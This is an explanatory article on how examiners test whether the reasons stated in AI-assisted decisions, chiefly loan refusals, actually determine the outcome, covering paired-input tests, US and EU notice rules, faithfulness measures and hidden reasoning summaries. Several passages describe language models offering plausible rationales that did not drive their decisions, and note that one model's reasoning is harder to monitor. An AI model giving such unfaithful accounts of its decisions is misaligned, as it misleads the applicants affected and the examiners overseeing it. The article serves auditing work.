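# Auditing AI-assisted decisions: how to test whether the stated reasons determine the outcome

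## Decision records, stated reasons and what it means for a reason to bind

In an AI-assisted decision, a computer model supplies an outcome, a score or a recommendation about a person or case. Lenders use such systems to decide on credit, employers to screen job applicants, and public agencies to handle benefit and immigration cases. Many of these systems also produce reasons, ranging from a standard phrase in a letter to several paragraphs of explanation. Part of auditing these decisions is finding out whether the reasons produced the outcome or merely accompany it. Here, an *examiner* is anyone who checks this afterwards and did not make the decision, such as a regulator, an internal auditor, a court expert or a researcher.

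The examiner starts with the *decision record*, which is whatever the organisation keeps about one decision: the inputs, the system version, any reasoning text, the reasons, the outcome and any human sign-off. A *stated reason* is a factor the record gives as a ground for the outcome. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, observes that organisations usually keep the inputs and the outcome, but less often record which rule somebody applied, to which material and with what limits. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, add that a record has to capture what actually happens, because daily practice tends to differ from the written procedure.

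### Three kinds of AI-assisted decision

In consumer credit, a scoring model turns the items in an application into points and compares the total with a cut-off. The lender then attaches reason codes, which are short standard phrases for the items that hurt the applicant most. *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a set of sample notices from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), includes a letter for scored applications with reasons such as "Type of occupation" and "Insufficient credit experience". The record of such a decision holds the input values, the model version, the score, the cut-off and the codes. With a simple points table, anyone can work out the codes by arithmetic. With a complex model, they may come from an approximation such as LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one applicant's case and presents that model's coefficients as the explanation. *Justifiability and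 AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) calls the result a rationalisation, because a straight line can touch a curve at one point without following the whole curve.

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can instead take the application and the lender's policy as text, write out its reasoning step by step and then give a decision. The text it writes before the decision is the *recorded reasoning*, also called the chain of thought. A usable record of such a decision includes the full instructions to the model, the application, any documents the system looked up, the model version and settings, the recorded reasoning, the reasons the lender passed on to the applicant, and the outcome. Recorded reasoning comes before the decision and so could influence it, unlike a code that software attaches to a finished score.

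Sometimes the system only recommends a decision and a person signs it. IPIC, a tool used by the UK Home Office, recommends the next immigration action in a case. The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that staff accept or reject each recommendation. The record of a signed decision needs to include the recommendation, what the screen showed, what the person did with the recommendation and the person's own reasons. In its guidance *What goes into an explanation?*, the ICO asks organisations to make clear how and why a person reached a judgement with the help of an AI output. One file may therefore hold two sets of reasons, the system's and the person's, and they may not agree.

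### A declined loan

In an invented loan application, the applicant earns 4,000 a month and owes 1,840 a month in debt payments, so the debt ratio is 46%. The lender's limit is 43%, which at this income allows payments of 1,720. The lender also asks for at least twelve months in the current job, and the applicant has three years. The lender declines the application and records one reason, "Excessive obligations in relation to income", a phrase from the CFPB checklist. In a variant, the applicant started the job five months ago and everything else is the same. The checklist also includes "Length of employment".

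Stated reasons *bind* an outcome if changing them would change the outcome (dependence) and changing anything the record leaves unstated would not (exclusivity). Let D(s, u) be the decision, where s is the set of facts the stated reasons cite and u is everything else about the case. Dependence requires that D(s′, u) differ from D(s, u) when s′ changes the cited facts so that the stated reasons no longer hold. Exclusivity requires that D(s, u′) equal D(s, u) for every alternative u′.

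An examiner can test either condition with *paired inputs*, two versions of one case that differ in a single factor. To test dependence, the examiner lowers the debts from 1,840 to 1,700, which brings the ratio to 42.5%, and leaves the rest of the application alone. A *flip* is a pair of runs in which the decision differs, and this pair will flip if the lender's system follows its policy. Lowering the debts to 1,740 would not test dependence, because the ratio would be 43.5% and the stated ground would still apply. To test exclusivity, the examiner keeps the debts at 1,840 and changes something the record does not mention, such as the postcode. If applicants with a 46% ratio get loans in one district but not in another, the outcome depends on something the record omits, even though the ratio may also matter a great deal.

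Exclusivity, read strictly, is a demanding condition. If the lender would have accepted a guarantor, for example, the lack of one contributed to the decline, but hardly any record lists everything an applicant lacked. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes present features whose absence would change the outcome from absent features whose presence would. (It calls the absent ones "sufficient reasons", which is not the usual meaning of the term, explained below.) In practice, an examiner has to name in advance the unstated factors to test, and a pass covers only those factors.

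A language model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, list several causes: randomness in how the model generates text, changes in the documents it retrieves, hidden routing between models, and updates by the provider. The examiner therefore needs a *rerun baseline*, which is how often the decision changes when the examiner runs the identical case again.

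Suppose the model declines the original application in 96 runs out of 100 and approves it in 4. Two independent runs of that application then disagree with probability 2 × 0.96 × 0.04, or about 8%. If the model approves the application 94 times in 100 when the debts are changed to 1,700, a run of the original and a run of the changed version disagree with probability 0.96 × 0.94 + 0.04 × 0.06, or about 90%, far above the 8% baseline. If the decisions differed in only 9 of 100 pairs when the postcode was changed, the examiner would have no evidence that the postcode mattered, though it could still have a small effect that the test didn't detect.

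### Necessary and sufficient reasons

A *necessary reason* is one without which the outcome would have been different. A *sufficient reason* would have produced the outcome by itself. Suppose the lender's rule is to decline an application if the ratio exceeds 43% or the applicant has been in the job for less than twelve months. The high ratio in the original application is then both necessary and sufficient for the decline.

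In the variant, however, the lender still declines if the debts fall to 1,700, because five months in the job is too short. It also declines if the debts stay at their original level and the time in the job rises to fourteen months, because 46% is too high. The applicant gets the loan only if both change. Each reason is sufficient for the refusal and neither is necessary, so the decision is *overdetermined*.

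Testing reasons one at a time can mislead an examiner. If the record of the variant gives only the ratio, dependence fails, because changing the ratio alone does not flip the decision. An examiner who stops there may wrongly conclude that the lender's system ignores debt, when the ratio was a good ground and the record left out another. If the record gives both reasons, they bind as a pair, because changing both flips the decision and, under the lender's rule, changing anything unstated does not.

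*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) defines these notions formally for classifiers whose inputs are all yes-or-no features. In its example, a college admits anyone who passed the entrance exam and also has at least one of an earlier application, high grades or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but does not have high grades. He has two sufficient reasons for admission, the exam with the earlier application and the exam with the work experience. Only the exam is necessary, because it belongs to both. The paper allows the statement that a decision was made "because" of a property only if that property is the sole sufficient reason, so no such statement can be made about Greg. For a single stated reason, meeting this condition comes close to binding. The paper also defines a weaker statement for overdetermined cases, that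 a decision would stay the same even if one feature changed, because of another feature. For example, the lender would decline the variant even if the debts were lower, because the applicant has been in the job for only five months.

### What an examiner can change

So far the examiner has changed facts in the application. With a language model, the examiner can also change the recorded reasoning or the model's internal state, but results from one kind of change do not carry over to the others.

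Changing a fact shows whether the outcome depends on that fact, but not how. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports an audit of hiring systems that varied the qualifications and identity cues in job applications and observed the decisions. The paper states that the audit does not establish whether an explanation faithfully represents the model's internal computation.

An examiner can test whether the recorded reasoning affects the decision by changing a sentence in it. The examiner leaves the debts at 1,840 in the application, replaces the sentence that puts the ratio at 46% with one that puts it at 42.5%, and has the model continue from there to a decision. If the decision flips, the written figure affected it. If it does not, the model may have taken the ratio straight from the application, in which case the decision can depend on the debts even though the paragraph about them has no effect.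 The examiner can't run this test on a reason code attached to a score, because the score is produced before the code.

Designers can build a system so that its recorded reasons determine its decisions. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, which matches patients to clinical trials. Its logic solvers derive the eligibility decision from explicit conditions and list the "pivotal conditions", those that would reverse the decision if they changed. When a language model states its reasons in free text, there is no guarantee that those reasons determined the decision.

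A model's internal state is the set of numbers it computes between input and output. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes inspecting these numbers, steering them by degrees and editing them. An examiner might find a numerical pattern that tracks the applicant's debt burden. This would show that the information is present, but not that the decision used it. To test whether it did, the examiner has to weaken or remove the pattern and see whether the decision changes. The result is evidence about how a fact reaches the outcome, which neither of the other changes can isolate.

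### What binding is not

Binding is easy to confuse with other good properties of a decision, such as accuracy. Suppose a record correctly reports the applicant's ratio as 46% and gives it as the reason for declining, but the lender's system declines every application from the applicant's postcode whatever the ratio. The stated reason is true but has no effect on the outcome.

A decision can also be lawful when its stated reason does not bind. Suppose the system ignores debt and declines the variant application only because of the short time in the job. Lenders may ordinarily require a minimum time in a job, so the lender was entitled to decline, even though the ratio cited in the record played no part. Whether the notice to the applicant is lawful is a separate question. Under the CFPB instructions, ticking the closest factor on the list is not enough if the lender used a different one.

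A plausible explanation is one that a competent reader finds convincing. A language model might decline a loan application, citing the right clause of the policy and writing a clear paragraph about the 46% ratio. If the examiner then lowers the debts to 1,200, a ratio of 30%, the model might decline again and write an equally clear paragraph about low savings. An experienced loan officer could accept either paragraph on its own.

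*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that a provider can log enough to meet its monitoring duties and still be unable to tell whether a document lookup, a call to an outside tool or the model's own output settled a disputed case. Suppose a complete, time-stamped log contains the credit report, the ratio calculation, a fraud score from an outside service and the decline, and the stated reason is the ratio. When the examiner reruns the case without the fraud score, the system approves the loan, so the decline depended on a factor that the stated reason omits.

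Some researchers question whether audits should look for reasons that bind. Babic and colleagues distinguish motivating reasons, which move an agent to act, from normative reasons, which justify the act, and argue that people subject to automated decisions are owed justification. They use the example of an appeals judge, who reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion without trying to discover what moved the trial judge. *Follow the Norm* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI-generated explanations. It holds that accountability rests on the account an actor offers, so even an after-the-fact rationale is useful evidence of the model's priorities.

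This view has some merit, since a decision can be defensible whatever produced it. But Babic and colleagues allow in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal. They also imagine an otherwise fair system for allocating organs that marks patients down for driving a red sports car. Anyone who learned of that rule would rightly stop trusting the system, but a review of the stated reasons alone would not reveal it.

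### Levels of access

Which tests an examiner can run depends on what the organisation hands over.

| Access | What the examiner can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | Check the arithmetic, compare the reasons with the policy, look for patterns across many files | Any direct test of what would have happened had the case been different |
| Running new cases | Measure the rerun baseline and test paired inputs; edit recorded reasoning, if the interface lets the model continue from supplied text | The internal route from a fact to the outcome |
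| The model itself | All tests on new cases, plus inspecting, steering and editing the internal state | Facts about the original decision that nobody recorded |

The auditing literature uses other names for the kinds of access. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query the system and observe its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and intermediate computations, and "outside-the-box" access covers code, documentation and internal test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also puts logs in that last category and treats it as separate from the other two. The separation is right, because an examiner may have a complete file but no way to run a case, or may be able to run cases but lack a complete file.

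According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), outside researchers often have black-box access, while internal teams may see everything. A lender that rents its model from a provider has the prompts, logs and retrieved documents but not the weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this grey-box access and consider it the most common kind in practice. They also warn that providers sometimes update a model without notice. If that happens between the decline and the audit, the examiner who runs new cases is testing a different system from the one used to decline the applicant, and may never know it unless the record includes a version number.

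## What the law asks of stated reasons, and why measures of faithfulness disagree

US lenders have had to explain rejections to applicants since 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against discrimination in lending. A creditor that refuses credit must state its "principal reasons" or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, the rule that implements the Act, sets out the details. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces the duty to two purposes. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, and it wanted applicants to learn where they fell short so that they could improve their position or correct an error.

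### What the reasons must describe

A lender can't meet the duty by writing that the applicant failed its internal standards or missed the qualifying score, according to the regulation's text as reproduced by a user of BankersOnline, a compliance site for banks. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, also requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that used a scoring system may cite only factors the system scored, and may not leave out any that was a principal reason. A lender must give the actual reason even when the applicant may not see its connection with creditworthiness (the CFPB's example is the age of a car). It need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are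 unlikely to help.

Many lenders combine a score with a human review, and the reasons they give for a refusal must then come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the lender refused the application because of the score alone, it cites scored factors. If the applicant passed the score but a loan officer then refused the application, the lender cites what the officer reviewed, even if the score had used the same facts. If the score was inconclusive and the officer then refused the application, the lender cites factors from both stages. An examiner can't apply these rules unless the decision record shows which stage ended the application.

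Some lenders also refuse applications automatically when one negative factor is present, and they must then disclose that specific factor. The 43% limit in the invented loan application works this way, so the lender must give "Excessive obligations in relation to income" as the reason.

The variant in which the applicant also has only five months in the job is harder. If the lender's software checks both limits and the applicant fails both, a notice that cites only the debt ratio omits a ground for the refusal. But if the software checks the ratio first and stops there, the lender never considered the time in the job, and a notice that cites only the ratio arguably describes what happened. The applicant could then pay down the debts, reapply the next month and be refused again for too little time in the job. The commentary does not address this situation.

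It permits more than one method of picking reasons from a score. The lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. The lender may instead use the average among all applicants, or any other method that gives substantially similar results. Suppose the invented lender replaces its two limits with a points table, and the applicant receives 20 points for debt and 15 for time in the job.

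| | Debt | Time in job |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 15 |
| Average just above the pass mark | 45 | 25 |
| Shortfall | 25 | 10 |
| Average of all applicants | 50 | 48 |
| Shortfall | 30 | 33 |

Debt is the leading reason under the first method, and time in the job is the leading reason under the second. A lender that reports only one reason could report either and still be following a method the CFPB accepts.

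The CFPB used to supplement these rules with Circular 2022-03, on credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03, on the use of the sample forms. It withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Shanklin and colleagues report that the statute and the official commentary have not changed, and that a final rule of April 2026 left the notice requirements alone. That rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, under which a neutral practice could count as discriminatory because of its results, but kept the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. In late 2026, an examiner who finds an inaccurate notice should therefore cite the regulation and its commentary, not the circulars.

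### What bank supervisors have found and asked for

The clearest published finding on reasons is in the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025). CFPB examiners visited car lenders that used machine-learning scores, some with more than a thousand input variables. They found that the lenders had not done enough to ensure that their notices complied with the law, and had not validated that their process for selecting reasons produced accurate results. The examiners told the lenders to test and validate their methods. The lenders rewrote their policies and submitted reports on their validation work, which the CFPB was still reviewing at publication.

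The finding is limited as evidence. To protect lenders' identities, the CFPB writes "institutions" even where a finding may concern only one, so readers can't tell how common the problem was. The document also doesn't describe what would count as satisfactory validation. The CFPB cited Circular 2022-03 when it stated that lenders must be able to validate any after-the-fact explanation method, but it withdrew that circular four months later. An examiner can still argue that the commentary's accuracy requirement calls for validation, though the commentary is less explicit.

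In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation loosened their general guidance on banks' models, replacing the guidance that had applied since 2011. They also rescinded the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, mainly concerns banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, although they may still act on violations of law.

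SR 26-2 is of little use for checking stated reasons. Its validation section covers the soundness of a model's design and how its outputs compare with real outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid. A model can predict defaults very well while the software attached to it issues the wrong reason codes. The guidance also excludes generative AI, including language models, and simple rule-based processes. The invented lender's system is therefore outside the guidance if it uses a language model or only applies the 43% and twelve-month limits in software, but a statistical credit score would be covered.

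The OCC issued a separate framework for generative AI on 4 November 2026. It uses the term "Super Intelligence", which the executive branch now prefers to "artificial intelligence". National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* describes it as a resource for the OCC's own examiners that creates no new requirements for banks. It covers what a system is authorised to do, the consequences of error, controls, oversight, recovery from failure, and assurance that the controls keep working. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) reports that the framework puts instant credit decisions in its highest risk level. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the ability to explain or trace outputs among the factors that examiners may weigh. Examiners therefore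 have grounds to ask a bank how it knows that its stated reasons are the real ones. None of these accounts describes a test that would answer that question, and Greenberg Traurig's mentions no mandatory scoring formula.

### The European right to an explanation

Under Article 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, someone subject to an automated decision can demand meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.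 It suggested that telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result might be sufficient. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests.

The lender could follow the Court's suggestion on the original loan application by saying that a ratio of 43% or less would have led to approval. That statement would be false for the variant, because the applicant would also have needed more time in the job.

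Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from organisations that use high-risk systems, which include most systems for credit scoring of individuals. A person significantly affected by the resulting decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act as adopted in 2024 made this right applicable from 2 August 2026. The right covers only systems classed as high-risk, so an examiner has to check that the classification rules already apply to the system in question.

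### Three measures of faithfulness

The US and European rules both require an accurate account of the decision, but neither specifies how to measure accuracy. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately represents what the system's output depended on, and have proposed many measures of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues compare three in detail.

Let p(x) be the score that the system gives to its own decision in case x, which for the loan is the probability of a decline. Let R be the set of factors that the explanation cites. DeYoung and colleagues, who worked on systems that classify text, introduced two measures in 2020:

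Sufficiency = p(x) − p(x with only R kept)

Comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x with R removed)

A low sufficiency value is good because it means the cited factors alone support the decision almost as strongly as the full case did. Comprehensiveness should be high, which means the decision loses its support when those factors are removed.

An examiner can delete words from a text, but an application with the debts deleted would be incomplete, and a lender might refuse it for that reason. Here, "removed" therefore means replaced with values the lender accepts, which are a ratio of 42.5% and three years in the job. Suppose everything else about the applicant is already acceptable, and repeated runs give these results.

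| Debt ratio | Time in job | Probability of decline |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 5 months | 0.98 |
| 46% | 3 years | 0.96 |
| 42.5% | 5 months | 0.95 |
| 42.5% | 3 years | 0.06 |

In the first row, the variant, the record cites only the ratio. To compute sufficiency, the examiner keeps the ratio and replaces the five months in the job, which gives 0.98 − 0.96 = 0.02, close to the ideal value of zero. To compute comprehensiveness, the examiner replaces the ratio and keeps the time in the job, which gives 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03, about as bad as this measure gets. Neither measure has a built-in pass mark, but under any reasonable threshold the stated reason passes the sufficiency test and fails the comprehensiveness test. If the record cites both reasons, sufficiency is 0 and comprehensiveness is 0.98 − 0.06 = 0.92, so the explanation passes both tests.

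The measures disagree because the decision was overdetermined. Sufficiency measures roughly whether the ratio was enough to produce the decision, which it was. Comprehensiveness measures roughly whether the ratio was necessary, which it was not. Neither measure fully tests whether the reason binds. Comprehensiveness is close to the dependence condition, but sufficiency covers only part of exclusivity, because it replaces the unstated factors with one set of values, while exclusivity concerns every alternative set.

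The third measure, infidelity, applies to explanations that give each factor a number. Yeh and colleagues introduced it in 2019:

Infidelity = average over I of [φ·I − (p(x) − p(x − I))]²

Here φ is the list of numbers in the explanation, and I is a change to the case. The explanation predicts that the change will lower the score by φ·I, and the actual fall is p(x) − p(x − I). Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower values are better.

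For the variant, let I mark which of the two factors the examiner replaces. Replacing the ratio alone lowers the probability of a decline by 0.03, replacing the time in the job alone lowers it by 0.02, and replacing both lowers it by 0.92. One explanation assigns 0.03 to the ratio and 0.02 to the time in the job. Another assigns 0.46 to each. If the examiner changes one factor at a time, the first explanation has an infidelity of zero, a perfect score, and the second has 0.189. Yet the first would lead a reader to think that neither factor mattered much. If the examiner adds the joint change and weights all three changes equally, the first explanation's infidelity rises to 0.252 and the second's falls to 0.126, so the ranking reverses even though the measure and the system are the same.

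Disagreement also has sources other than overdetermined decisions. Shanklin and colleagues construct a small scoring system with four yes-or-no features, in which switching a feature on never lowers the score. They compare three explanations of one output and find that the explanations disagree on which two features rank highest.

| Two highest-ranked features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
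|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The full score is 20. Each measure ranks a different explanation first, so a vendor could truthfully advertise any of the three as the most faithful. Because the system was built to produce this result, it proves that the measures can conflict but doesn't show how often they do in real lending.

### Three choices in every measure

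Shanklin and colleagues locate these conflicts in three choices that whoever designs a measure has to make. They write each measure in one form:

Faithfulness = A[ℓ(ω)], with comparisons ω drawn from ν

The distribution ν determines which altered cases the examiner compares with the original. The rule ℓ determines what counts as agreement between the explanation and the system's response in each comparison. The rule A combines the results into one number. The paper rewrites eight published measures in this form and shows that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

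In the variant, adding one joint change to the comparisons reversed a ranking. The replacement values also matter, because a replacement ratio still above 43% would leave the lender's ground for refusal in place.

Whether a measure considers the direction of a change can matter just as much. Suppose an explanation cites a factor, and replacing that factor raises the probability of a decline from 0.60 to 0.90. Comprehensiveness is positive only when support for the decision falls, so the score is −0.30. Another of the eight measures, the prediction gap on important features, uses only the size of the change, so its score is +0.30. The second measure is reasonable if the explanation is meant to show only that the factor mattered, but it is a poor choice for a denial notice, where the factor is supposed to have counted against the applicant.

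Most of the eight measures take the mean of their results, but faithfulness correlation uses the correlation between predicted and observed changes. If an explanation predicts changes of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 and the observed changes are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the correlation is perfect, although every prediction is ten times too large. Infidelity would penalise the exaggeration. A mean can also hide a single bad failure among many good results, while a worst-case rule would reveal it.

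The paper concludes that faithfulness is one requirement with some details left unspecified. A list of factors could mean that the decision depended on them or that they were enough to produce it, and there is no definite claim to check until someone settles which. On this view, the measures fill in those details differently, so they are neither rival theories of faithfulness nor noisy estimates of one quantity, and the choice among them should depend on what the explanation is for.

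This is persuasive for reason codes, though the paper's argument is partly circular. It finds that all eight measures share a standard of accuracy, the system's scores on altered inputs, but it includes only measures that use those scores. The framework therefore leaves out tests of whether the system's internal computation used the stated reasons, which someone might require of a faithful explanation. It also covers only lists of factors and numerical weights, so it does not directly apply to a language model's recorded reasoning. The paper's case study excludes human intervention in the decision.

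### Which choices the notice rules settle

To find out how far the law settles the details left open, Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022 and that the bank later applied to patent. The procedure starts from a reference profile that the lender would approve and switches its factors to the applicant's values one at a time. It repeats this in every possible order and averages each factor's effect. This average, called a baseline Shapley value, is the factor's share of the gap between the applicant and the reference. The notice then lists the factors with the largest shares.

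In the variant, the ratio and the time in the job can be changed in either order. If the ratio changes first, it raises the probability of a decline by 0.90, and the time in the job adds 0.02. If the time in the job changes first, it adds 0.89, and the ratio adds 0.03. The averages are 0.465 for the ratio and 0.455 for the time in the job. The bank's researchers use log-odds, a rescaled probability, but the steps are the same. A notice with room for two reasons would correctly list both, but a notice with room for one would list only the ratio, because its average is 0.01 higher.

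The law gives some guidance on which reference profile to use. A denial notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and it is meant to show the applicant what fell short. Shanklin and colleagues argue that both points favour a reference close to the pass mark, and they note that the first method in the official commentary uses one. The bank's procedure allows this, but its published illustration uses the favourable 75th percentile of each factor, which compares the applicant with someone who qualified easily. The case for a reference near the pass mark is good, but the law does not require one, because the commentary's second method uses the average of all applicants.

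The law gives much less guidance on factors that work together. In an example from the paper, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The procedure splits the 4 evenly between credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the whole 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the figure for credit use were a reporting error, an applicant reading the notice would have no reason to check it.

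An examiner might instead rank factors by what happens when each one changes alone. That works in this example, but in an overdetermined decision such as the variant, it assigns almost no importance to either factor. The commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason but doesn't define how to rank reasons with a joint effect, so it doesn't settle which method to use. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a replacement rule either.

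They leave the other two choices, what counts as agreement and how to combine the results, for future work. The commentary narrows these choices somewhat. Infidelity tests claims about how much each factor mattered, which a notice need not include, but an examiner can still apply it to the numbers the lender used to pick its codes. The ban on omitting principal reasons counts against relying on sufficiency alone, because the variant passed that test with one of its two reasons missing.

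Stated reasons must relate only to factors actually scored, but both of DeYoung and colleagues' measures can miss a violation of this rule. Suppose the notice for the original application cites the ratio and also "Insufficient credit experience", which the lender's system ignored. Sufficiency is still 0 and comprehensiveness is still 0.96 − 0.06 = 0.90, so the notice passes both tests despite the false reason. Shanklin and colleagues compare only notices of the same length to avoid rewarding longer lists, but that does not identify which reason had no effect. To find it, the examiner has to vary each stated factor separately, under several settings of the others in case more than one factor was enough to produce the decision.

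The duty also applies to each refusal. If a lender validates its method on 1,000 notices and reports that 95% named the right reasons, 50 applicants still received inaccurate notices. The 95% figure means little unless the lender also reports which reference profile it used, which factors it changed together, what response it counted as agreement, and how it combined the results.

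## What an examiner can learn from the record alone

An examiner who has the file but can't run new cases can start by checking whether the reasons were produced before or after the decision. If the lender's template asks a language model for a decision and then for reasons, the reasons can't have affected the decision. The same is true of a reason code attached to a finished score. If the reasons come first, they may have affected the decision, but the order doesn't prove that they did. In particular, a model that reasons at length before it answers may reach a refusal during that reasoning and then begin its answer with a list of reasons. Finding out whether the earlier text had any effect requires experiments that edit it.

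The examiner also needs to know which system wrote each text. Suppose a language model declines the loan application on Monday, and on Tuesday a cheaper model drafts the letter to the applicant using only the file. The letter's sentence about debt is then a guess about why the first model declined the application, though the guess may be correct. The same problem arises if one model does both jobs, because in a new session it has nothing from Monday except the text the lender supplies, and the provider may have updated it overnight. The record should therefore list the time, model version and input separately for each text, including any that a member of staff later signed.

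### Summaries in place of reasoning

A lender that rents a model from a large provider may never receive the recorded reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its Claude models as of November 2026, no setting returns the raw text. Customers can get a summary, but a different model writes it and the reasoning model never receives it. The summary therefore can't have influenced the decision, even if it closely follows reasoning that may have. On recent Claude models, customers get the summary only if they request it.

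OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking*, both as of June 2026, describe hiding the raw reasoning and providing a summary on request. OpenAI's sample summary is in the first person ("I'm looking at a straightforward question"), so a reader could easily mistake it for the reasoning itself. Vercel, a cloud hosting company, uses the same summary setting in its sample code for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI reported that month that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, so even the full text may be less useful to an examiner than it once was.

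Lenders that want the full text of a model's reasoning can run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, published by OpenAI, explains how to return the complete reasoning of the company's open-weight models and notes that OpenAI's hosted models don't offer this.

An empty reasoning field is easy to misread. With Anthropic's models, an empty block means that the model reasoned but the customer didn't receive the text. If there is no block, the model may have skipped reasoning because the request was simple. Faults can also leave the field blank. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent reproduced a problem that left one type of summary empty on several GPT-5 models. Google's *Gemini の思考*, the Japanese edition of the Gemini guide, advises developers to allow for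 empty or missing summaries.

Usage data from OpenAI and Google includes the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model used for reasoning. In OpenAI's example, reasoning took up 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens. If the loan file holds a 90-word summary and a count of 6,000 reasoning tokens, the examiner knows that the summary leaves out nearly everything the model wrote.

Anthropic also returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which its servers decrypt when a conversation continues. The lender can't read this copy, but storing it preserves evidence that the provider might later be able to open. OpenAI and Google have comparable encrypted fields. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer is not a reliable substitute, because several recent Claude models may refuse. Any explanation the model does write in its answer is also a separate text from the reasoning, generated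 at a different point in the output.

### Re-deriving the outcome

The examiner can check whether the outcome follows from the recorded reasons, wherever those reasons came from. In a *re-derivation test*, the examiner applies the recorded rules to the recorded facts and compares the result with the recorded outcome. The declined loan passes this test because its 46% ratio is above the limit and the recorded outcome is a refusal.

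The test needs the version of the rule that applied on the day of the decision. Suppose the lender lowered its limit from 45% to 43% on 1 June and refused an applicant with a 44% ratio that week. The refusal follows from the new limit but not from the old one, and an examiner who has only the current policy manual might not notice that the limit had changed. The test also needs a rule that gives a definite answer. Two competent people could disagree about whether five months in a job amounts to "unstable employment", but not about whether it is less than twelve months.

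A failure is usually more informative than a pass. If the record gives the ratio as 41%, within the limit, but lists it as the reason for refusal, then the figure, the rule or the reason is wrong, or somebody mishandled the case. The examiner may not know which, but the stated reason doesn't support the outcome. A pass shows only that the outcome agrees with the record. The postcode-based system described earlier would also pass for any applicant whose ratio happened to exceed the limit.

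A pass means more when a fixed rule computed the decision from the recorded facts, as in VERDICT, the clinical trial system described earlier. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes a similar design for choosing among software services. Given a goal, such as preparing a regulatory report, the system removes the services that policy forbids, ranks the others and selects the best. It saves a "decision artifact", a record of the candidates, the policy result for each and the grounds for the choice.

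Chernov tested a prototype with published policies for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. The test consisted of six questions that an auditor would have to answer from the record alone. For comparison, Chernov used the log of an ordinary admission checker, which accepts or rejects one proposal at a time.

| Audit question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
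| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which service handled it? | Yes | No |
| What else did the system consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected alternative? | Yes | Yes |
| Was a compliant alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can an auditor re-derive the decision and check it? | Yes | No |

"Yes" means the record was enough to answer the question. A lender could adapt the list by recording whether its system considered a smaller loan or a guarantor, and why it rejected each. A US denial notice doesn't have to include this, but it would help an examiner work out whether the lender could have approved the applicant on other terms.

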